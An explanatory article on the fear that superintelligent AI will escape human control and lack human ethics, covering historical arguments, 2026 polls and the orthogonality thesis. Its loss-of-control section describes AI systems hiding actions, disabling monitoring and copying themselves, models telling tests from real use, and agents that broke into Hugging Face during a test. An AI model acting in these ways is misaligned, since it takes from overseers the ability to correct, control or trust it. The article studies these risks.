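# The fear of losing control to AI that surpasses human intelligence, and the claim that machines will not share human ethics

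## What do people mean when they say AI will escape control and decide without human ethics?

The fear of losing control to artificial intelligence (AI) is the worry that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves and then be unable to direct, correct or stop them. A New Zealand newspaper printed a version of this fear in 1863, before electronic computers existed, and several founders of computer science returned to it in the 1950s and 1960s. The popular form of the fear includes the claim that a machine may well reason better than a person, but its decisions on important matters will lack the ethical basis of human thought.

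Whether that is a good argument depends on what its words mean, and people use nearly all of them loosely.

### The machines in question

Most of the present worry concerns general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. The best-known kind is the large language model. A developer trains it on large amounts of text to predict and produce language, and then usually trains it further to behave as the developer wants. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain how these models work in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with over 100 expert contributors and an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. A model consists of layers of simple processing units, joined by connections of varying strength. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts those strengths. Nobody writes down rules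 for the model to follow, and researchers still understand its inner workings poorly.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as running programs or using websites. If someone asks a chatbot to repair a piece of software, it replies with suggested code. An agent given the same request opens the files, changes them, runs the tests and tries again. Many agents are built on a language model, but they differ greatly from chatbots in practice because a chatbot's suggestions do nothing until a person acts on them.

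A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans in almost every intellectual field, so a program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps to reach a final goal. If a mother takes a second job to pay for her daughter's schooling, the wage is an instrumental goal and her daughter's welfare is a final one. A machine's "goal" means the outcome its behaviour tends towards, and the term does not imply that the machine has desires or is conscious.

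Developers can get a machine's goal wrong without noticing. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues recount, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced the same behaviour, so the agent's behaviour did not show which goal it had learned. Alignment is the degree to which a system's goals and conduct match what people intend or value, and this agent was misaligned in a small and harmless way.

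### Three things called "loss of control"

People can lose control to AI by choosing to hand decisions over, without any machine doing anything hostile. For example, a hospital lets software read its scans, its staff fall out of practice, and some years later nobody there is able to overrule the software. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control. They cite a clinical study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. They also cite an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of an AI system's suggestions, and corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI. These are small effects in narrow tasks, far from a society losing the ability to govern itself. But it is plausible at any scale that convenience erodes the skill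 and attention people need to correct AI.

Another complaint is that people can no longer follow what a system does. They remain formally in charge and still have the off switch, but they do not know when to use it. Being unable to follow the work is familiar and does not alone mean losing control. Few patients can follow what their surgeon does, and they judge surgeons by results. People lose control when they cannot check the results either, because the results come too fast or too late, or because the tests mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

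In the version familiar from films, a system resists attempts to stop it. It might hide its actions, disable monitoring, or copy itself to other computers. This scenario is the main subject of the loss-of-control chapter in the International AI Safety Report 2026, which defines loss of control strictly: one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. An agent that deletes the wrong files does not meet this definition, because somebody can still shut it down.

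For such a scenario to occur, an AI system would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability in harmful ways, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. A customer-service chatbot has far less opportunity than an agent with access to a cloud computing platform.

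Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. They also found that experts disagreed widely about the future, with some calling catastrophic outcomes implausible and others taking human extinction seriously. Their judgement on existing systems came before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, as METR reported in August.

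In all three cases, people lose the power to direct, correct or stop a system, or to recover that power. One case can also lead to another. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes loss of control as more likely to emerge gradually than all at once, as models gain influence over social and economic life and over decisions. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both place duties on developers to assess and reduce the risk, though definitions still vary widely. If one person says that control is already slipping away and another replies that anyone can pull the plug, both can be right, because the first means over-reliance and the second means rebellion.

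### The argument in four steps

Set out in order, the popular argument runs:

1. Machines will surpass human intelligence.
2. Their conclusions will not rest on human ethical fundamentals.
3. They will hold, or take, critical decisions.
4. People will be unable to correct them.

Steps 3 and 4 alone amount to loss of control. Step 1 is meant to make step 4 believable, and step 2 explains why the result would be bad.

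For the argument to work, step 1 requires machines to surpass people in the abilities that affect control, such as long-term planning, persuasion, deception and evading oversight. It does not require superintelligence. Exceptional mathematical ability matters here only if it brings those abilities with it, which it might.

Bengio and colleagues report that by the end of 2025, leading AI systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The same systems had trouble counting objects in a picture. These figures were soon out of date. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities by how long the same tasks take skilled people, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete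 tasks of 16 hours or more. METR's standard is success half the time, which is looser than "reliably", and it warned that its tests are unreliable beyond 16 hours. None of this is superintelligence, but rejecting step 1 because AI systems are weak relies on outdated information.

Step 2 is probably the least clear of the four, though it sounds the clearest. It can mean that machines will give different answers from those a decent person would give, or that they may give the same answers but lack whatever would make those answers ethical judgements. Candidates for this ethical grounding include feeling, understanding, upbringing and acting for moral reasons. A machine can lack ethical grounding and still give fair answers, as a pocket calculator does whenever it splits a restaurant bill.

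The fear follows only if a machine's ethical answers are wrong on important matters, or if someone shows that missing grounding eventually produces wrong answers. People who make the popular argument often claim that the grounding is missing, then proceed as if they had shown that the answers will be bad. A more careful defender can appeal to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The argument also depends on there being human ethical fundamentals for a machine to lack, and people disagree considerably about ethics.

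Step 2 also differs from the propensity that Bengio and colleagues list among their conditions. A harmful propensity can come from a malicious person's instructions or from a botched training target like the coin, and the absence of a conscience doesn't explain either case. A system with no ethical grounding may also have no tendency to undermine anyone.

Step 3 makes two claims, that machines will *hold* critical decisions or that they will *take* them. Machines will hold such decisions if people hand them over under the ordinary pressures of cost, rivalry, and the belief that early adopters keep their advantage. Machines can take such decisions only if somebody has first deployed the machines with enough access and permission. Far less has to go wrong for the first claim to come true than for the second, and most of the evidence about over-reliance applies only to the first.

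The last step is the strongest of the four claims because it says that people will be *unable* to correct the machines, not just slow or reluctant to do so. People might fail to notice the error, notice it too late, have no means to act, or depend on the system so heavily that switching it off would be worse than leaving it on. The failure also has to be general, meaning that if one operator misses the problem, no regulator, rival company or second AI system monitoring the first would catch it either. Some experts find loss of control implausible because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

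A person can consistently accept some of these steps and reject others. A chess program surpasses every human at chess and has no ethics, but nobody fears it because it makes no critical decisions. An engineer may be certain that machines will never have a conscience and that people will always be able to shut them down. A supporter of democracy may expect machines to behave admirably and still object to rulers whom nobody can remove.

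### From Butler to Kissinger

The main historical versions of the argument differ in how much they rely on each step, and the oldest directly contradicts step 2.

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a Christchurch newspaper, Samuel Butler applied the new theory of evolution to machinery. He wrote that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had, and that people were giving them a self-regulating power that would do for machines what intellect had done for humans. Over the ages, he predicted, humans would become the inferior species by submitting to machines, as more people each day spent their lives tending them.

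Butler's machines, however, are morally better than we are. They have no jealousy, avarice or guilty conscience, and they treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs, because they need human labour to feed, repair and reproduce them. Butler allows that they may one day reproduce without human help. The letter ends by calling for every machine to be destroyed at once, and adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, since the letter also imagines two steam engines producing offspring. Still, it includes steps 1, 3 and 4, and describes people losing control to machines that treat them kindly.

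Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the theoretical groundwork for computing, emphasized step 1. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes his 1951 warning that a machine that can think might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Turing adds that even if people stayed in charge, perhaps by cutting the electricity whenever it mattered, humanity would still "feel greatly humbled". He thus allows that step 4 may be false but still finds the prospect disturbing. But in another talk that year, *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, he said he expected machines to take control at some stage.

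Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, proposed the first proper mechanism for step 4. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described existing draughts-playing programs that adjusted their own strategy from the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could clearly beat the people who had programmed them. He used this example to answer the public's belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it, and that machines must therefore always stay subject to their makers.

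Wiener's deeper point was that people may well be able to understand any machine eventually, but possibly not until long after it has finished the job. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he gets no signal of where his limbs are. Similarly, people with a working off switch may learn too late that they should have used it. This argument does not need step 1. Wiener said explicitly that machines can be faster than people at a task without exceeding them in intelligence.

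Wiener's ethical worry was that people would give machines the wrong purpose, and he did not dwell on what machines lack inside. He borrowed examples from stories in which magic grants wishes too literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener's example for step 3 was nuclear war. Nobody can train a machine on real nuclear wars, so its makers would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener therefore advised the makers of a machine that nobody can interrupt in time to check, before starting it, that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire". Because the fault in all these cases lies in the instruction, his version of step 2 is much easier to defend than a claim that machines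 lack a conscience.

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known argument for step 1 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Step 4 is entirely about that condition. Good nevertheless opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

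The diplomat Henry Kissinger made the statement closest to today's popular argument in *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018). He became interested in AI through a conference talk on a program that plays the board game Go, and concluded that human society is unprepared for AI philosophically, intellectually and in every other way. He combined steps 2 and 3 in his fear that the technology would lead to a world that relies on machines driven by data and algorithms and not governed by ethical or philosophical norms.

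To support step 2, Kissinger argued that algorithms are mathematical interpretations of observed data and do not explain the reality that produces the data, so the world will grow more mysterious as they drive more of human activity. He also raised a worry that earlier writers had hardly touched, that AI might change human thought and values even while it achieves the goals people set for it. People would then be judging AI by values it had helped to change. The philosopher Yuk Hui (2019), in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, reads Kissinger's essay as saying that a technology rooted in Enlightenment thought is now overtaking the philosophy it came from, which is why Kissinger called for a new philosophy.

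There is a gap in Kissinger's argument that machines without understanding will also lack ethics. A system that cannot explain why its answers are right might still give answers that most people would endorse, and people often judge rightly without being able to say why.

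## How many people fear losing control to AI, and what do they fear?

In 2026, several pollsters asked thousands of Americans whether they shared some version of the fear of losing control to AI. Between 17% and 73% said they did, depending largely on the question. Most people say they are worried when asked directly, but fewer pick an out-of-control machine as their main worry about AI, and hardly anyone names AI among the issues that matter most to them.

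### How the question changes the number

The 73% comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. The pollsters asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Of those who answered, 38% were very concerned, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% had little or no concern.

Even someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in fifty can honestly answer "somewhat concerned". Other pollsters asked for a stronger commitment. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) gives the results of a poll by Public First, a London polling company working for the news site Politico, which asked Americans to rate the risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) covers a poll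 by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos that asked how high people thought various risks were, including human extinction. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports on a poll by The Argument, an American online magazine, that asked voters whether AI was likely to drive humanity extinct.

| What respondents said | Share | Dates (2026) and sample | Source |
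|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| At least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | The Express Tribune |
| High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% | 9–13 October, 2,545 adults (half of them for some questions) | The Pulse of NH |
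| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% | 29 May–3 June, 3,008 registered voters | Jain |
| "Almost certain" that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 17% | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | The Express Tribune |

All these polls except The Argument's took place within five weeks of one another, and chance accounts for only a few points of the difference in their results. Most of the difference must come from the questions, though the pollsters also recruited people in different ways. The claim that most Americans fear AI could end humanity is fair if fearing it means treating it as a real possibility, but false if it means expecting it to happen.

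None of these questions mentions control. A terrorist who used a perfectly obedient AI system to design a virus would also threaten human survival, and many people seem to have something like that in mind. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing harm.

People who choose misuse as the greater danger in a poll may also fear AI acting on its own. CBS News and YouGov asked 2,051 adults about both dangers on 16–18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

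The same thing happens when pollsters ask what to do about AI. In the Public First poll, 48% said that AI was already "good enough" and that developers should pause, while 31% wanted development to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, of which 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose having companies stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The wordings differ in other ways too, but the option to slow down probably attracted many people who would otherwise have backed a pause.

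### What people fear more

Extinction ranked last among the five risks that The Pulse of NH lists from the ABC, Post and Ipsos poll. The shares of respondents who saw a high risk were 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for AI eliminating many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54% for greater economic inequality.

That last answer expresses a fear of passive loss of control. Nearly twice as many Americans see a high risk of dependence on AI as see a high risk of extinction. Majorities of both parties rate the risk of dependence as high (68% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans), while only 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans say the same of extinction. People may think dependence is more likely, and they may still think extinction would be far worse. If gradual dependence counts as losing control, a clear majority of Americans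 fear losing control to AI.

Some fears of losing control are economic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that voters who had to choose between AI disrupting the economy and AI falling out of human control leaned towards economic disruption as the greater concern. It also describes focus groups in which young Americans worried that AI was shifting power from workers to employers. They feared losing control to the people who own the machines, so even a perfectly aligned AI would not reassure them.

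In October, the Associated Press and the NORC research centre found that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents could rate both as important without choosing between them. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporters that his first concern was self-driving trucks taking his job. He then brought up *The Terminator*, a film about killer robots, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

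Chapman University in California surveys Americans every year about their fears. In April 2026 it surveyed 1,221 adults, and 51.9% were afraid or very afraid of AI harming the political process, which ranked third behind corrupt officials (61.1%) and a new world war (58%). AI hurting the economy ranked seventh at 49.7%. These figures come from Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, which adds that Chapman had never before asked specifically about fears of AI. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) described AI as climbing the ranks, but there were no earlier AI rankings to compare. The other AI fears that Marketplace places in the top 25 concern the environment, jobs and personal relationships, not machines escaping control.

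### How firmly people hold the worry

Many voters say AI is likely to cause human extinction, but that belief seems to make almost no difference to their priorities. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely, while only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Since 25% called extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue, about 2% did both. So roughly 7% of the voters who think extinction is likely treat AI as a top issue, against about 5% of everyone else. Both figures are approximate because of rounding.

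That would be very odd if people meant "likely" literally. Jain and a colleague argue that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. People may also feel, like Theusch, that they can do nothing about it, or may tick "likely" to express a general unease. But the headline's "don't care" goes too far, because voters could choose only two issues, and someone who chose prices and health care could still care about a third.

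Re-interviewing the same people is another way to test whether their answers mean much. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 1,241 people who were surveyed in February–March and again in June–July. Their answers about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean that people kept the same positions relative to one another and 0 would mean that the first answer would not help predict the second. These people had opinions, but a fair number changed them within four months. Views on something as remote as a machine takeover could well be less stable.

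General concern about AI has changed little since 2023, while AI systems have become much more capable. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a survey of 3,488 adults in June, found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That share rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since.

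Poll answers about AI's overall effects changed little after the events of the summer. In March, Quinnipiac found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, it found 53%. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, found that 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, with a margin of error of three points. Yet 69% of the same people had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, and 73% worried that those companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. None of the questions repeated over time was about losing control, so that fear could have grown without affecting these results.

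### Which decisions people want to keep

The popular argument also claims that machines will make critical decisions, and few Americans want that. Between 5 July and 1 August 2026, researchers led from Rutgers University asked 5,154 adults about AI's role in hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on any of these without human supervision. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, would keep AI out altogether. Others would let AI assist, with 34% saying so for hiring and 26% for parole.

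The respondents were volunteers from online panels, whom the researchers matched to the population by age, region and similar traits. Matching cannot guarantee that volunteers think like everyone else, even in a large sample. Still, 72% of them had used a major AI tool, and Quinnipiac's March telephone poll, which called random numbers, points to nearly the same share. The Rutgers sample therefore does not seem to overrepresent AI enthusiasts or people who refuse to use AI.

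People may object to AI because machines make mistakes, or because machines lack something that a human judge has. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac University telephone poll, included a question that set aside the first reason. Pollsters asked 1,397 adults to suppose it were proven that an AI tool read medical scans more accurately than a human. Even then, 81% preferred a combination of both, 14% wanted a human alone, and 3% wanted AI alone.

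Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, interprets this as a lack of trust in AI. But someone who trusts the machine completely might still ask for both, because two readers can catch each other's mistakes. It is harder to justify the choice of the 14%, who would knowingly accept a less accurate result. Still, reading a scan involves little ethical judgment, so the answers cannot show that people want a conscience involved.

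In the same poll, 80% said they would refuse a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor. Only 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets, with 36% in favour. If people objected to machine decisions mainly because machines have no ethics, one would expect more opposition to AI selecting targets than to AI supervising workers. Perhaps people object most to machines making decisions about *them*. This is only weak evidence, because one question was about a personal choice and the other about a policy. Experiments can separate people's reasons far better than polls can.

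### How people describe the fear themselves

People posting on online forums choose their own topics instead of answering a pollster's questions. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) collected 2,428 posts from 2023 to 2025 from two communities on the discussion site Reddit. Members of r/AIDangers discuss the risks of AI for society, and members of r/ChatbotAddiction discuss their own compulsive use of chatbots. Language models sorted the posts into 14 themes, and a separate program scored the emotions in each.

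Of the 1,185 posts in the theme counts, 39% dealt with addiction, relapse, coping and mental health. Another 14% dealt with autonomy and control, and most of those concerned alignment, extinction and AI agents. We can learn little about the general public from these shares, because one of the two forums exists to discuss addiction. Posts about control and technical safety scored highest for fear, while posts about dependency scored highest for sadness and disgust. However, a program that classifies emotion in text may score a calm discussion of extinction as fearful.

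The posts express a range of fears. One user was "genuinely terrified" after following experts on AI risk and panicked about dying young. Others compared humanity's future position to that of livestock, as Butler had done more cheerfully. Another user, who could not get past an automated customer service system to reach a human, feared a future at the mercy of "apathetic AI agents". That complaint comes closest to the claim that machines lack human ethics.

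The dependency posts are also about losing control, but of one's own habits rather than of an AI that tries to escape. One person described exchanging almost 13,000 messages with the same chatbot, and others said they had tried to quit and relapsed.

### Where the fear is weaker

A Russian survey asked about loss of control more directly than most of the American polls. The polling company Russian Field and the science site Naked Science asked 1,800 adults online, on 3–6 November 2026, whether fears that AI could escape human control as it develops further were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18% called the fears definitely justified and 41% rather justified, while 31% called them exaggerated. Some respondents who called the fears justified may not feel them personally.

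Among Russians, the fear was weakest in the young. Of those aged 18–29, 49% thought it justified and 41% thought it exaggerated, compared with 68% and 24% of those over 60. In the United States, by contrast, the Associated Press and NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reports growing worry.

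Among Americans, the fear is less common on the political right, but still widespread. Public First found that 60% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 were worried about at least a moderate risk of destruction by AI, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters.

People who use AI regularly are often less worried about it. In the Annenberg survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. Chapman found a smaller gap when it asked about AI's effect on politics: 46% of weekly users were afraid, compared with 55% of people who never use it. Rutgers found almost no gap, with 48% of daily users worried, compared with half of all adults. The differences may arise because using AI reassures people, or because worried people avoid it.

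People who say they know more about AI seem to worry more about it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, against 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But what people say they know is a poor guide to what they do know. In the Rutgers study, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of AI, but when asked to judge whether 12 statements about it were accurate, daily users got 49% right, no better than chance.

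### What AI researchers think

Many people who build AI systems share the public's fear to some degree, which suggests that it does not come from ignorance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The research group AI Impacts surveyed the main group from 15 to 24 October 2023. The response rate was 15%.

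One question asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 researchers who received this version. Half of them answered 5% or less, and a minority with much higher answers pulled the mean up. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The word "disempowerment" brings this question closer to loss of control than a question about extinction alone, because humanity could survive and still lose the power to direct its own affairs.

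The researchers' 5% is a probability, while the public's 73% is the share of people who feel some concern, so comparing the two does not show that experts are relaxed. A researcher who gave that 5% answer could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that she was very concerned, just as few people would board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing.

The survey is three years old, and AI Impacts published a newer edition in September 2026. Because 85% of the invited researchers did not reply, the results depend heavily on who did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Researchers who are alarmed about AI may also be more likely to reply, which would raise the risk estimates.

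The audience at a public Harvard University event on AI risk shows how much this can matter. Before the event, they answered a slightly altered version of the same question, and their median answer was in the 40–60% range. They had chosen to attend, and most were not the sort of people AI Impacts had surveyed, so their answers can't be generalized to other groups.

Wording also seems to affect the answers of experts who have published papers on AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the group asks about several topics in more than one way because earlier rounds showed that seemingly trivial changes to the questions altered the answers.

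In a more recent but much smaller survey, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Like the American public, most of the researchers saw the greatest dangers in how people might use AI.

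Yet 48.5% of the 103 researchers expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and 29% expected it to be bad. Among the American adults in Annenberg's survey, 18% expected a positive effect on the country over ten years and 39% expected a negative one. The researchers seem to share the public's fear but also to expect far more benefit from AI, though the two surveys asked different questions and 103 people are too few to settle much.

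We can't tell from these numbers whether the fear is correct. A majority can be wrong, and experts whose estimates range from 0% to 100% cannot all be right. The answers of 241 large language models to the AI Impacts question came out at about 10%, but the models learned from human writing, so they are hardly an independent opinion. Anyone can judge a weather forecaster's 5% chance of rain by checking thousands of her earlier forecasts. Nobody has such a record for human extinction, so we can judge a researcher's 5% only by the reasons behind it.

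## Does greater intelligence bring better ethics?

Researchers who worry about superintelligence often argue that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would not necessarily know better than to harm it. They usually base this on the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to the thesis, "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". If the thesis is right, machines could surpass human intelligence without sharing human ethics.

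Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, or working out what actions will bring about a given result. This is narrower than the everyday meaning. Someone who devoted her life to counting the grains of sand on a Philippine island could be a genius by his definition, though most of us would hesitate to call her intelligent. He suggests that people expect intelligent machines to have human motives because humans are the only highly intelligent beings they know. Even people as different as the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill have similar minds compared with the full range of possible minds. A machine need not share any of their concerns, and could have the single final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. This "paperclip maximiser" has since become the stock example in the debate.

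Armstrong defends the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* but concedes that it is false if taken literally. An agent whose goal is to become stupid will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is will never get much done. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to handle. He claims only that highly intelligent agents with more or less any other final goal can exist. Anyone who denies this has to say that, for some such goal, a human society would be bound to fail to build an efficient system with that goal, even with huge resources, a million years and every incentive to succeed. I find that very hard to believe, so the thesis seems to me secure as a claim about what is possible.

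### One planner, two goals

Suppose a hospital has software that predicts the results of two plans. Plan A would save 8 patients for £100,000, and plan B would save 6 for £20,000. The software picks A if its goal is to save the most lives, and B if its goal is to spend the least. Its predictions are the same in both cases, so the choices differ because of the goal, not the facts.

With better predictions, the software finds that plan A would save only 5 lives because it relies on a drug that will arrive late. With the life-saving goal, it switches to plan B. With the money-saving goal, it was already choosing B, but it switches to A if it finds that B has hidden costs of 90. Each improvement in prediction makes the choice serve the goal better without changing the goal.

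Real hospitals care about both lives and money. Let *v* be the value that the planner puts on one life, in the same units as the costs. On the original figures, plan A is worth 8*v* − 100 and plan B is worth 6*v* − 20, so A is worth more if *v* is more than 40. Better forecasts can change that threshold by correcting the number of patients or the costs. But the planner cannot use them to work out whether a life is worth more than 40, because no fact about drugs, beds or budgets determines *v*.

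Greater intelligence can even make a bad goal more harmful. Software that searches more widely for ways to spend less will find plan C, treating nobody, which costs nothing. A sufficiently inventive planner whose only goal is to save lives might also do harm, by taking organs from healthy visitors to give to patients.

### Can a belief move anyone to act?

The example assumes, without argument, that the planner's goal stays the same while its knowledge grows. But a planner that learned enough might come to believe it ought to save lives, and act differently as a result.

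David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without some desire, even beliefs about what it would be good to do. People who believe a building is on fire head for the exit only because they want to live. If Hume was right, the money-saving software could believe that it ought to save the most patients and still continue to cut spending instead.

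Hume's view is controversial, and Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could hold without it. Even if some beliefs motivate on their own, a strong enough standing desire could outweigh them, as a smoker's craving outweighs her belief that she should quit. Or an agent might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. People might also be able to build a system that has nothing resembling human beliefs and desires but still steers reliably towards some result.

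Bostrom adds that even if every fully rational agent would grasp the moral facts and act on them, an agent could excel at prediction and planning while lacking some other part of full rationality. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom takes no position, since the man could excel at planning either way.

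A narrower definition of intelligence makes the thesis easier to defend, but also makes it less obvious that a machine able to overpower humanity would be intelligent only in that sense.

### Do clever people have better goals?

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, rejects what he calls the practical version of the thesis. He argues in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. He says it widened their sympathies and helped bring about the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. In his view, anyone who believes this about people cannot also believe that knowledge has no effect on what an agent wants.

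Aaronson accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, just as some brilliant people care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it would take some effort to separate intelligence from good goals so completely, because the machine would have to master moral philosophy, if only to deceive people, without ever applying it to its own goal. He therefore proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", in which the angle between intelligence and goals is large but less than a right angle.

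His main evidence is the Second World War. He says most professors who supported the Nazis were mediocrities, with Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions, while the Allies attracted a remarkable share of the world's best scientists and philosophers. Armstrong lists counterexamples, including the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller and the physicist Philipp Lenard, both committed Nazis, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme. Lenard had won a Nobel Prize, so he was not a mediocrity. Neither man's examples prove much, because each chose them to support his point. Many of the scientists who fled to the Allies were Jewish, so they had reason to oppose Hitler regardless of their intelligence.

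The history of moral progress is better evidence, but it can be explained without assuming that knowledge changes people's final goals. A commenter on *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, replies to Aaronson that knowledge helps people achieve their goals, and that most people already have some moral goals, such as reducing the suffering of those around them. A reader who learns from a freed slave's memoir how a slave family suffers may turn against slavery because she already cared about suffering. The memoir would not have that effect on a reader who cared only about paperclips. It is difficult to tell from history whether education gave people new final goals or helped them see what their old ones required.

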